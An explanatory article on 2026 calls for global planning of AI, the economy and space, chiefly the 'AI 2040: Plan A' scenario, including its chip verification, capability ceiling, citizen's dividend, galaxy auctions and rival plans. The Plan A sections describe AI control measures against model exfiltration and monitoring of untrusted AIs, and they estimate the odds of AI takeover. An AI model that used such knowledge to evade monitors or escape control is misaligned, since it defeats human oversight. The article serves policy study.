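# Global master plans for AI, the economy and space, and the mixed record of central roadmaps

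## What would a global master plan cover, and who is asking for one?

A global master plan for AI, the economy and space would be a single document that sets goals, an order of steps and responsibilities across all three. It would have to decide how fast companies may build more capable AI and who inspects them, who receives the income once machines do much of the paid work, and who may use or settle places beyond Earth. Calls for planning on something like this scale came in 2026 from a former technology executive, nearly 2,000 signatories of a statement drafted by economists, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Most of them asked for a plan or part of one, while the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wrote one out year by year.

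### Plans, roadmaps, programmes and central planning

People use the word "plan" for several different things. A roadmap is a dated sequence of technical or policy steps that many organisations agree to follow, though nobody needs to be in charge. For example, chipmakers and their suppliers may aim at the same year for the next generation of chip. A directed programme has a body in charge, public money and a stated goal. The usual example is Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon. In central planning, one authority makes the decisions about resources that would otherwise be left to prices and many separate choices. A ministry is planning centrally if it tells each steel mill how much to make and where to send it, but not if it only taxes the mills. A master plan may include any of these or none.

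A master plan also differs from a vision of a good future, because it has to explain how to get there. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* surveys hopes for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It reports that most describe an end state and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly and it is still unsettled who will hold power. The survey also separates visions that fix a destination from visions that fix only a process, such as a lasting right to leave any community, and let the outcome emerge. A plan built around a process is less vulnerable to mistakes about the goal.

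Two scales distinguish the proposals better than the label "master plan" does. The first is how many domains a proposal covers, from AI alone to AI, the economy and space together. The second is how much a single authority decides. At the low end, proposals urge many bodies to prepare but bind none of them. Further along, governments tax, license or prohibit, while prices and private decisions still determine who makes what. At the high end, one authority allocates the resources itself.

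The Centre for Future Generations used a related axis when it sorted its AI scenarios by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. That axis concerns who builds the technology, but a proposal can let many companies build it while a very small group sets the rules. The number of domains a proposal covers also doesn't determine how much authority it needs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. That proposal covers one domain but would take a great deal of authority to enforce.

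### What planners would have to control, and why the calls came in 2026

Most of these documents center on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that superintelligence did not exist in April 2026, so every plan for it concerns something nobody has observed.

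Compute, by contrast, is physical. It consists of the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems, and planners care about it because they can count it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because each uses as much electricity as an entire power plant supplies. The blog's author wrote some of the text of Plan A, so he is well informed about it but not neutral. Verification means inspection and monitoring that let each party to an agreement check that the others comply. For AI, it would mostly involve auditors and monitoring equipment in chip factories and data centres. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary equipment will be ready in one to two years, so a government that signed an agreement now would rely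 on cruder checks at first.

People who call for a plan mostly cite the speed of change. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI says that leading systems have gone from completing tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and will soon handle projects that take months if progress continues. As an early sign in the labour market, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Stanford study of the occupations that generative AI affects most, where employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16 percent in relative terms while employment of their experienced colleagues stayed about the same. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who was on leave at the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in the release that accompanied Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said that steam, electricity and computers each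 gave societies decades to adapt, but that AI may give them only a few years, and that nobody can improvise institutions in the middle of the change.

This is a good argument for starting early but a weaker one for a single plan, because plans go out of date sooner when technology moves fast.

### The Center for Tomorrow

Dex Hunter-Torricke worked for Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt before he left the technology industry in October 2025. He then founded the Center for Tomorrow, a UK-based nonprofit that takes no money from the big technology companies. Research Live's *We are entering ‘the most disruptive moment in history’* (2026) covered its launch event in London on 19 February 2026. In his founding essay, *Another Future is Possible*, Hunter-Torricke writes that he concluded "there is no plan" after nearly two decades in meetings with the people who were supposed to be planning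 for the future.

He asks for a new economic model and a "Global Marshall Plan", named after the American aid that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. The economic model would separate people's security from the market value of their work through progressive taxes on companies that profit from AI, well-funded support for workers who lose their jobs and, in many countries, an unconditional basic income. Under the Global Marshall Plan, rich countries would share AI technology and the surplus it produces with the rest, and the money would go to clean energy, health care, education and adaptation to climate change. He combines the two proposals because he regards inequality, climate, geopolitics and AI as one problem, and he blames both politicians and technologists for treating them separately.

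Hunter-Torricke's proposal is more an appeal for a plan than a plan itself. He estimates that roughly ten years remain in which to act, but he attaches no budget to the Global Marshall Plan and names no body to run it. He concedes that no major government has these ideas on its agenda. He also writes that nobody, including him, has the answers, and that people will have to build, test and rebuild the solutions. That approach does not fit well with a single global scheme, since testing and rebuilding usually go better when several versions are running at once. The proposal does not cover space, although he once sat in mission control for SpaceX launches. In September he was still making his case, this time to charitable funders. Philanthropy Australia's *Don't wait for the panic* (2026) reports his plea for action now and not in twenty years.

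### The economists' statement and OpenAI's blueprint

"We Must Act Now" asked for less and drew far more support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement and released it on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatures, including those of 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later it had close to 2,000, from signatories as far apart as Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of that change and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

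Those two requests are different, and a signature does not show which one a signatory cares about. Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described the profession as driving in fog and wanted a coordinated effort to see better. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wants to redirect the technology itself, because he regards the pursuit of AGI as in effect a programme to push people out of meaningful work. Axios said so many people agreed because the text was short and vague, which seems right. Fortune (2026) noted that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and that the signatories do not claim to have answers. Görgen complained that the signatories assign no specific duty to anyone, do not settle who would pay for or control the new institutions, and write about "our economy" as though the gains and losses would fall evenly across countries.

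John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to the steering. He wrote that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Both he and Korinek accept that policymakers don't know what is coming. Korinek concludes that waiting for certainty means acting too late, while Cochrane concludes that acting without knowledge will block benefits nobody can yet see.

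OpenAI had been more specific three months earlier. Its "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", released on 6 April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and pay the returns to every citizen. It also proposes higher taxes on capital gains at the top, taxes related to automated labour, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. According to The Decoder, extra unemployment support would start automatically when indicators of disruption crossed set thresholds and end when conditions settled. For AI itself, OpenAI proposes audits of the most powerful models, prepared responses for dangerous systems that have already spread, and a global network of AI institutes that would share information and run joint evaluations. The proposals focus mainly on the United States.

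OpenAI makes a conventional argument, in passages reproduced in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, that markets normally work well but industrial policy has a place where new technologies bring risks that existing institutions cannot manage. OpenAI does not settle how to finance the fund. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size hand over 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares. OpenAI stands to gain or lose a great deal from whatever rules follow, and it partly acknowledges this conflict of interest by naming itself among the firms in which wealth might concentrate. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the document, presents the company's ideas as early and exploratory, for others to refine, challenge or choose among democratically. By June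 OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

OpenAI's proposal still drew the charge of central planning. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) welcomed the help for new businesses but argued that the taxes would slow investment and that governments have shown themselves unfit to run the fund. These are serious objections to redistribution, but they do not show that OpenAI wants central planning in the strict sense. A fund that buys shares leaves prices and managers to allocate resources, at least until it owns enough of the market to direct them.

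### The document that joins all three

Few serious documents cover AI, the economy and space together. The closest is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, citizens receive a dividend from AI income, and rules for dividing up space come later. Space gets the least attention. Astral Codex Ten reports that the authors moved it to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

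Established bodies and company heads launched or proposed initiatives in the same weeks, mostly on AI alone. China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July to work on global AI governance. Görgen also describes three proposals from American company heads, each modelled on an existing regulator. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants compulsory outside testing and a legal power to block releases, along the lines of the US aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Altman proposes a US-led forum resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would make access to the technology depend on accepting its standards. As Görgen describes them, none of these initiatives extends to space.

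| Proposal | Domains | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on superintelligence | AI | An enforcer that the text leaves open |
| Amodei's testing regime | AI | A national regulator with power to block releases |
| We Must Act Now | Mainly the economy | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Mainly the economy, with AI safety | National governments, through taxes, a fund and audits |
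| Center for Tomorrow | AI, the economy and climate | States in cooperation, by means still to be worked out |
| Plan A | AI, the economy and, in an epilogue, space | The US and China jointly over chips and the pace of AI; companies still build the systems |

### What counts as a mixed record

Nobody has run a plan of this scope, so the evidence has to come from its parts: economic plans, large technology programmes, arms control and cooperation in space. Their record is mixed, in that some programmes reached their stated goals and others did not. The goal that counts is the one written down at the start, because sponsors tend to redescribe a disappointing result as the one they wanted. A programme can also reach its goal but take more money or time, harm more people, or crowd out more alternatives than its backers would have accepted had they known.

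The remaining test is whether the people in charge could find and correct an error before changing course became too expensive. This probably matters most for a plan about superintelligence, since such a plan is bound to contain errors. It also bears on the disagreement between Korinek and Cochrane. Acting before the facts are known is far less risky if the new institutions can reverse their mistakes, and Cochrane cites nuclear power as a case where he thinks institutions did not.

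## What does the most detailed plan, AI 2040: Plan A, propose?

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario for 2027 to 2040 in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, inspect each other's data centres and pay citizens a share of the income from the new machines. AI then improves under a shared limit until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field and the two governments hold it at that level. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040. The AI Futures Project released the scenario on 9 July 2026 with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of", along with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification, economics and space.

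### A recommendation in the form of a story

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the text as it stood in October, describes Thomas Larsen as the person who started the project and had the final say on its content. Larsen had earlier founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy. His five co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, the organisation's executive director, who used to work on governance at OpenAI. The guide is a detailed secondary source. Hamamoto, who works for a Japanese company that sells AI consulting, produced it with the help of AI and has since corrected several of its figures.

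AI 2040: Plan A predicts that AI companies will build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years. It says that if the companies keep racing, people will probably lose control of those systems. If the companies do keep control, a tiny group of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months, and Plan A warns that this could end in a global dictatorship. To guard against both dangers, the plan slows AI down and spreads it among many companies.

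The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, but this applies only to the policies. The project also predicts what would follow if governments adopted them, so it is fair to judge the growth and employment figures as forecasts. It puts the chance that governments carry out anything like Plan A at only 3 to 15 percent.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is written as a story because its authors believe most AI policies fail a test they call scenario scrutiny. In this test, someone who favours a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible account of it succeeding, and wherever the account stops being plausible, the policy is weak. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it provides much weaker evidence that the plan would work, because the authors choose the events and a coherent story is only one of many possible paths. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, describes the narrative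 as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty" and predicts that the real future will be harder for humans to understand.

### Counting the chips

In the scenario, officials in Washington conclude by the late 2020s that slowing only American companies wouldn't work, because Chinese companies would carry on. The president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A treats this as plausible because the Chinese government has similar worries about disruption and loss of control and, being behind in the race, would gain from an enforced tie. Plan A assumes an unusually wise American president but has every other country act in its own interest, including by cheating.

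Plan A's deal has to work between two governments that don't trust each other. Both would order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing.

The first year relies on simple checks. As Hamamoto describes it, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a measure based on a widely used Nvidia chip, must publicly declare their holdings. That much compute costs about $100 million. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company that holds more than about 2,800, or 0.001 percent of the world's total. Meanwhile, all new training stops, though companies can keep running their existing models. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres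 to confirm that nobody is training new models. By the end of 2029, most countries have joined the arrangement, called the Consortium.

Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the October text, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of compute. Inspectors at first can't trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images lead them to half of the missing compute, and governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

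On the scenario's own numbers, the missing one percent would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, worth roughly $18 billion, so near-perfect detection isn't enough to make the case for the plan. AI 2040: Plan A also calculates that a secret project with those chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, and its whole timetable depends on that estimate.

### A ceiling that rises and then stops

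Research restarts in 2030 under a capability ceiling, a limit on how powerful a system anyone may train. The two governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, and customers anywhere in the world can use them.

The Consortium also influences how AI improves, favouring bigger data centres over better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The authors call this principle reversibility. In a summary for policymakers added in September, they ask for self-destruct switches on data centres in case the agreement breaks down.

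In 2035, Plan A stops raising the ceiling on AI capability, leaving it at the level of top human experts. Such systems would be similar enough to today's that today's safety methods might partly work on them. If those methods fail, the plan falls back on "control", which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if its goals are bad. Astral Codex Ten describes network connections so slow that copying a model out of the building would take decades, guards who would search people for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies and countries that would watch one another and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Since the companies would no longer be racing, they would have no reason to abandon models that reason in readable text, which monitors can check. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one.

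The AIs' most important job during the pause is research on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. People would therefore depend on AIs they don't yet trust to work out how to make AIs trustworthy. Plan A proposes starting with whatever useful work people can get from the AIs under guard, using it to produce more reliable AIs, and only then handing over most of the research.

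Astral Codex Ten describes this as about ten years of work, but the scenario leaves only five years between the pause and 2040. The ten-year figure fits only if counted from 2030, when research resumes. The later steps are also only a year apart in Hamamoto's outline, where alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and the handover comes in 2040. Astral Codex Ten treats the handover date as flexible and argues that if the AIs thought they needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should let them wait.

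In the handover, AIs would take over what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but AIs would have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that they could refuse an order from a leader attempting a coup. By then, people would have transferred so many institutions and so much equipment to AIs that people could no longer shut everything down. The plan's final step would therefore be irreversible, even though reversibility is one of its principles, and its safety depends on alignment research having succeeded by then.

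### Open research and data centres within the rival's reach

Under "total research transparency", companies would have to publish almost all of their AI research, including how they trained their models. Inference, which means running finished models for customers, would stay private, so companies wouldn't have to publish what people asked the models.

Plan A gives three reasons for this openness. Rival companies and outside auditors could raise the alarm if a training method looked dangerous. Nobody could easily build a model secretly loyal to its owner or government. Dozens of companies could also catch up with the leaders, so no single group would hold all the power.

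But openness conflicts with reversibility, because nobody can take back a published algorithm any more than a leaked one. If the deal collapsed, every government would already know the best methods, and so would any secret project running on the missing 1 percent of chips. Slower progress in algorithms would reduce this problem but not remove it.

To discourage anyone from leaving the deal, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", adapted from the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy the centres before they could be captured. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Hamamoto notes that the targets are machines, not people,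 which is much of the appeal. But the proposal assumes that two great powers could attack valuable sites on foreign soil during a crisis and then stop.

### Why the authors also fear going too slowly

A longer pause would give researchers more time, but AI 2040: Plan A doesn't ask for fifty years, mainly because the deal might not last. Astral Codex Ten points out that some nuclear agreements survived for decades, while the one with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after a long pause and nobody had learned how to make advanced AI safe, the race would begin again.

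The hidden chips set a tighter deadline. If a secret project needs a little over ten years to become decisive, a deal made in 2029 has to achieve its purpose by about 2040. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspectors will no longer be able to find everyone who could train one, and governments could prevent that only by slowing the economy or intruding heavily on people's lives.

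The writer of Astral Codex Ten adds a consideration that the plan's main text omits. More capable AI might help to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. As alignment research makes AI safer, each further year of delay in building it gains less, while the danger from those other disasters accumulates. At some point waiting becomes riskier than going ahead. He thinks that point is decades away, not centuries.

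Plan A thus aims to finish the alignment research before the deal breaks down. Its designers can roughly estimate how long the deal might last, but nobody knows how long the research will take. If it takes thirty years, a schedule that ends in 2040 will be too short, and the parties would have to keep renewing an agreement that its designers expect to weaken.

### Growth, permits and the citizen's dividend

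Even with the limits in place, AI 2040: Plan A projects faster growth than any large economy has ever reached, with real GDP rising by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote that puts the world economy's growth over the 2030s at roughly 200-fold, or about 70 percent a year for ten years.

The forecast rests on the assumption that AIs and robots can replace human labour almost completely. The number of workers normally limits how fast an economy can grow, because it takes decades to raise and train more of them. If machines do the work, the workforce can grow as fast as factories make chips and robots, and some of those robots can build more factories. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives the scenario's figure for 2033 as 60 million AI agents running nonstop at 20 times human speed. On a simple count, that is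 as much thinking as 1.2 billion people could do if they never slept. Measured by the economic value of the work, machines in the scenario do about a fifth of it in 2032 and about 85 percent three years later.

Growth this fast could upset the agreement. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have grown about ninefold, enough for America to overwhelm China militarily. Somebody might also use the technology that cures cancer to make a biological weapon. The governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor.

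They also limit the total amount of compute and robots, of which the United States receives 35 percent, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent. Most of that 45 percent goes to nuclear powers and to countries that already have data centres or chip factories. Owners pay fees for permits to use compute and robots, and the US government distributes most of its fee income as a citizen's dividend.

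Published figures for the dividend differ. According to Astral Codex Ten, it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto reports that in the October text, every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035, and the minimum income in 2040 is $10 million. Webull already gave the $1 million figure soon after the plan came out, so the $1.6 million figure probably comes from an earlier draft. Both sets of figures allow for the steep fall in prices that the authors expect. The October amounts are in 2025 dollars, so $1 million should buy about as much, on average, as it did in 2025. Manufactured goods and mental work become very cheap, while land becomes more expensive because nobody can make more of it.

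Paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $270 trillion a year, some nine times what the country now produces. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that 50 percent growth in one year belonged in a realistic scenario, and pointed out that even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. AI 2040: Plan A describes its exact numbers as uncertain and expresses confidence only that AI will transform the economy and let governments build very large public funds.

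People outside the United States receive far less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors call this a concession to political reality and don't claim it is fair. By their figures, an American's dividend rises from about 37 times the foreign average in 2032 to about 110 times in 2035.

The share of people with jobs falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. In the scenario this is tolerable because the dividend replaces wages many times over. But AI could take over most office work without producing anywhere near 50 percent growth, and the permit fees would then be far too small to support the people who had lost their jobs.

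AI 2040: Plan A suggests that voters and politicians would agree to all this because AI forecasting tools would become good enough, and trusted enough, to convince them which policies work. Astral Codex Ten calls the middle part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy", and the description probably fits this assumption best.

### What companies and other countries would still decide

Under Plan A, companies still own their models, compete for customers and decide what to sell. They can no longer keep research secret, train systems above the ceiling or put large data centres wherever they like.

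Under Plan A, governments would ration compute and robots. By 2035 those two inputs would do most of the economy's work, so a quota that affects one industry today would by then limit nearly everything. This is not central planning in the strict sense, because no authority would tell a company what to produce or what price to charge. Séb Krier objected that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects that criticism.

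Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thought the plan left companies with too much control. He argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would take them over instead of leaving something so dangerous in private hands.

The United States and China would make the main decisions. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for access to AI, data centres on their territory and part of the new wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and considers their participation a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since few of them could do much with AI on their own. This arrangement may be practical, but it would give most countries little power to correct a plan for the whole world.

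### Dividing up the galaxies

The plan's provisions for space take effect after superintelligence is developed. Superintelligences would advise human governments on how to settle other star systems, and governments would allocate property there, with auctions to decide who gets how many galaxies. The AI Futures Project lists its supplement on space under "speculative analysis".

Owners would hold these rights permanently and could sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, by a reader who admires the rest of the plan, objects that the pre-AGI distribution of wealth would carry over into space, with some people buying up other people's galaxies.

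Property rights also need someone to enforce them, which is very difficult across the distances of space. A court on Earth could not stop a theft in a star system whose news takes thousands of years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives the example of two distant trading partners, Andy and Earl. Earl keeps his side of a bargain for two million years before he learns that Andy has been cheating, and warning Andy's other partners could take even longer. Without a common authority, it would also be hard to raise taxes for shared needs such as scientific research or defence.

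AI 2040: Plan A mentions one possible solution in its supplement. Every probe sent to settle another star system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that makes the colony respect the agreed rights. The settlers would have no say in this, since the AI would be aboard before the colony existed. If its instructions contained a mistake, a correction might take thousands of years to reach it.

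These details are tentative. In a discussion of the epilogue, a co-author replied for the AI Futures Project that it only sketches possible answers, and that people should by then mostly leave such questions to the AIs. He also conceded that making AIs competent enough at philosophy for this may be very hard, and wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully. The space part of Plan A is therefore closer to a procedure than a roadmap, and it works only if the earlier alignment research produced AIs with good judgement about values as well as AIs that obey.

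### Plans S, B, C and D

AI 2040: Plan A compares its plan with four other courses the United States could take in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of its six authors, estimated how most of these courses would turn out. In the table, "takeover" means that AIs with goals their makers didn't intend seize control. The third column gives the time from when AI can automate coding to when it could take over.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time available | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
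|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China and opens up research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the lead on safety | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to give up some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
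| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| S | Halts frontier development for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

Plan D is roughly a continuation of present policy, and all five authors who gave odds consider it the most likely. Companies spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety but otherwise race. In early 2030, AI automates coding, and AI software research moves at five times its current speed. A year later it moves at 10,000 times that speed and superintelligence exists. The safety work has to be done within that year. According to Hamamoto, Plan D allows about 200 years of work by safety researchers in total, compared with a million under Plan A.

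In Plan C, the leading company pauses when AI is about to automate its research, but its competitors catch up and it resumes after a few months. A variant, C+, adds domestic regulation, which gains a little more time. A deal with China fails in this story because the US government won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which it allows in Plan A.

Plan B uses force to gain time. The president merges the main American laboratories into a single project under his control and offers access to countries that join his coalition. Cyberattacks on China's projects lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to AIs and risking a war. AI 2040: Plan A expresses "complicated feelings" about Plan B, because it could gain more time than Plan C, but also worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

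AI 2040 says that Plan S, the alternative it finds hardest to reject, might be better than Plan A. Under Plan S, governments would ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing models. AI 2040 admits that well-meaning officials without much expertise would be less likely to get a simple ban wrong. It prefers Plan A because it expects a ban to collapse within about ten years. Researchers would have had only weaker models to study until then, so they would know less about alignment when the race resumed. The choice therefore depends on how long a ban would hold and how much researchers need advanced models to make progress on safety. The history of treaties offers some guidance on the first question but not on the second.

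Lifland describes his numbers as rough guesses, and the disagreements among his colleagues support that description. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover at about 70 percent, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent. If Greenblatt is right, a deal with China adds much less safety than the table suggests. Even under Plan A, the preferred plan, Lifland estimates a 28 percent chance of takeover and a less than 50 percent chance of a great future.

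In August the authors wrote that it might be better to change the order of the steps, regulating American companies first and extending the rules to other countries later. Their suggestions included a temporary pause on more capable models and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend around half of their compute on AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race considerably. He also guessed that AI had about a 50 percent chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. In the scenario, the United States and China don't reach their deal until the following year.

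## Why plan AI, the economy and space together?

The case for a single plan depends on how strongly AI, the economy and space affect one another. If the links are strong, a treaty on AI alone could fail because one country's economy pulled far ahead, or because one country claimed most of the solar system. If the links are weak, separate agreements would be easier to negotiate, and the failure of one would do less damage to the rest.

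### The race as a game

Plan A starts from the race between the United States and China, because neither country is likely to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better by cooperating, yet each has a reason not to. The table below shows illustrative payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American payoff before the Chinese one in each cell.

| | China slows down | China races |
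|---|---|---|
| US slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows down, the United States scores 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Racing is better for the United States either way. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and score 2 when they could have scored 3 by both slowing down.

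The real situation may be less bleak. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that leaders in both countries would want to slow down a very rapid takeoff, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power. The winner of a race might also lose control of its own AI. If leaders took those dangers seriously, racing alone might be worth only 2.5 to them instead of 4. Each country would then prefer to slow down unless it feared that the other would race.

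With the original numbers, a promise to slow down changes nothing, since each side still gains by breaking it. Verification helps by limiting how long cheating can go unnoticed. Suppose a deal lasts five years, and both sides race for the remaining years once either discovers that the other has cheated. A country that keeps the deal earns 3 a year, or 15 in total. A country caught cheating after one year earns 4, then 2 a year for four years, or 12 in total. If it is caught after two years, it earns 14, but if detection takes three years, it earns 16, which is more than it would have earned by keeping the deal.

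Forethought is fairly optimistic about detection, because each country spies on the other and would probably notice a sudden acceleration. The main weakness, it says, is that AI might improve so quickly that a cheat could overtake its rival before the rival found out. A single undetected year of cheating would then be worth far more than 4. This is a good reason to combine inspection with a limit on how fast AI may advance, as Plan A does. A known end date also encourages cheating, since in the final year neither side has any future cooperation to lose.

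The table also treats "slowing down" as one option, though it could mean many different deals. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead or who sets the limits. Washington is most likely to refuse the terms generous enough to attract China, such as access to American algorithms, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project calls the plan half of a deal because it explains how governments would see all the compute but contains no procedures for making decisions.

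Planners can answer that a broader agreement gives the United States and China more to trade. Forethought suggests that the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and protection of its sovereignty. A treaty that covered only chips and training runs could not include that offer. Forethought also argues that 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie. The two options are worth the same on average, so the argument depends on countries strongly wanting to avoid ending up with nothing, as most governments probably do.

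### How unequal growth could undo a deal

Suppose the AI agreement holds and both economies boom, but at different speeds. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the US economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, so the ratio of the US economy to China's rises each year by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25. After ten years, it has risen by a factor of 1.25^10, or about 9.3.

The slower economy would be about 1,000 times larger than at the start, so its people could be very rich. But its government would face a rival that had once been its equal and could now spend nine times as much on weapons. The government might then decide that the deal had been a mistake and leave while it still could.

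The size of the problem depends on whether growth is explosive. If the two economies grew by 3 and 2 percent a year, the ratio between them would rise by only about 10 percent in ten years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, consider three paths to 2030, and in the most modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. With so little added growth, an AI treaty would hardly need an economic chapter.

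Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why a gap between economies might widen by itself. Once AI and robots do the work, a larger economy can build more of them and so grow faster. In the simplest model, any country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could eventually leave everyone else behind. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

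The best objection is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only by making a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. This weakens the case for a separate economic treaty, because Plan A already requires companies to publish their research, which would help the slower economy catch up.

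Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled two rival economies after one gains a head start in AI of between three months and two years. In about 20 percent of the simulations, the follower eventually caught up. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital could adjust, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

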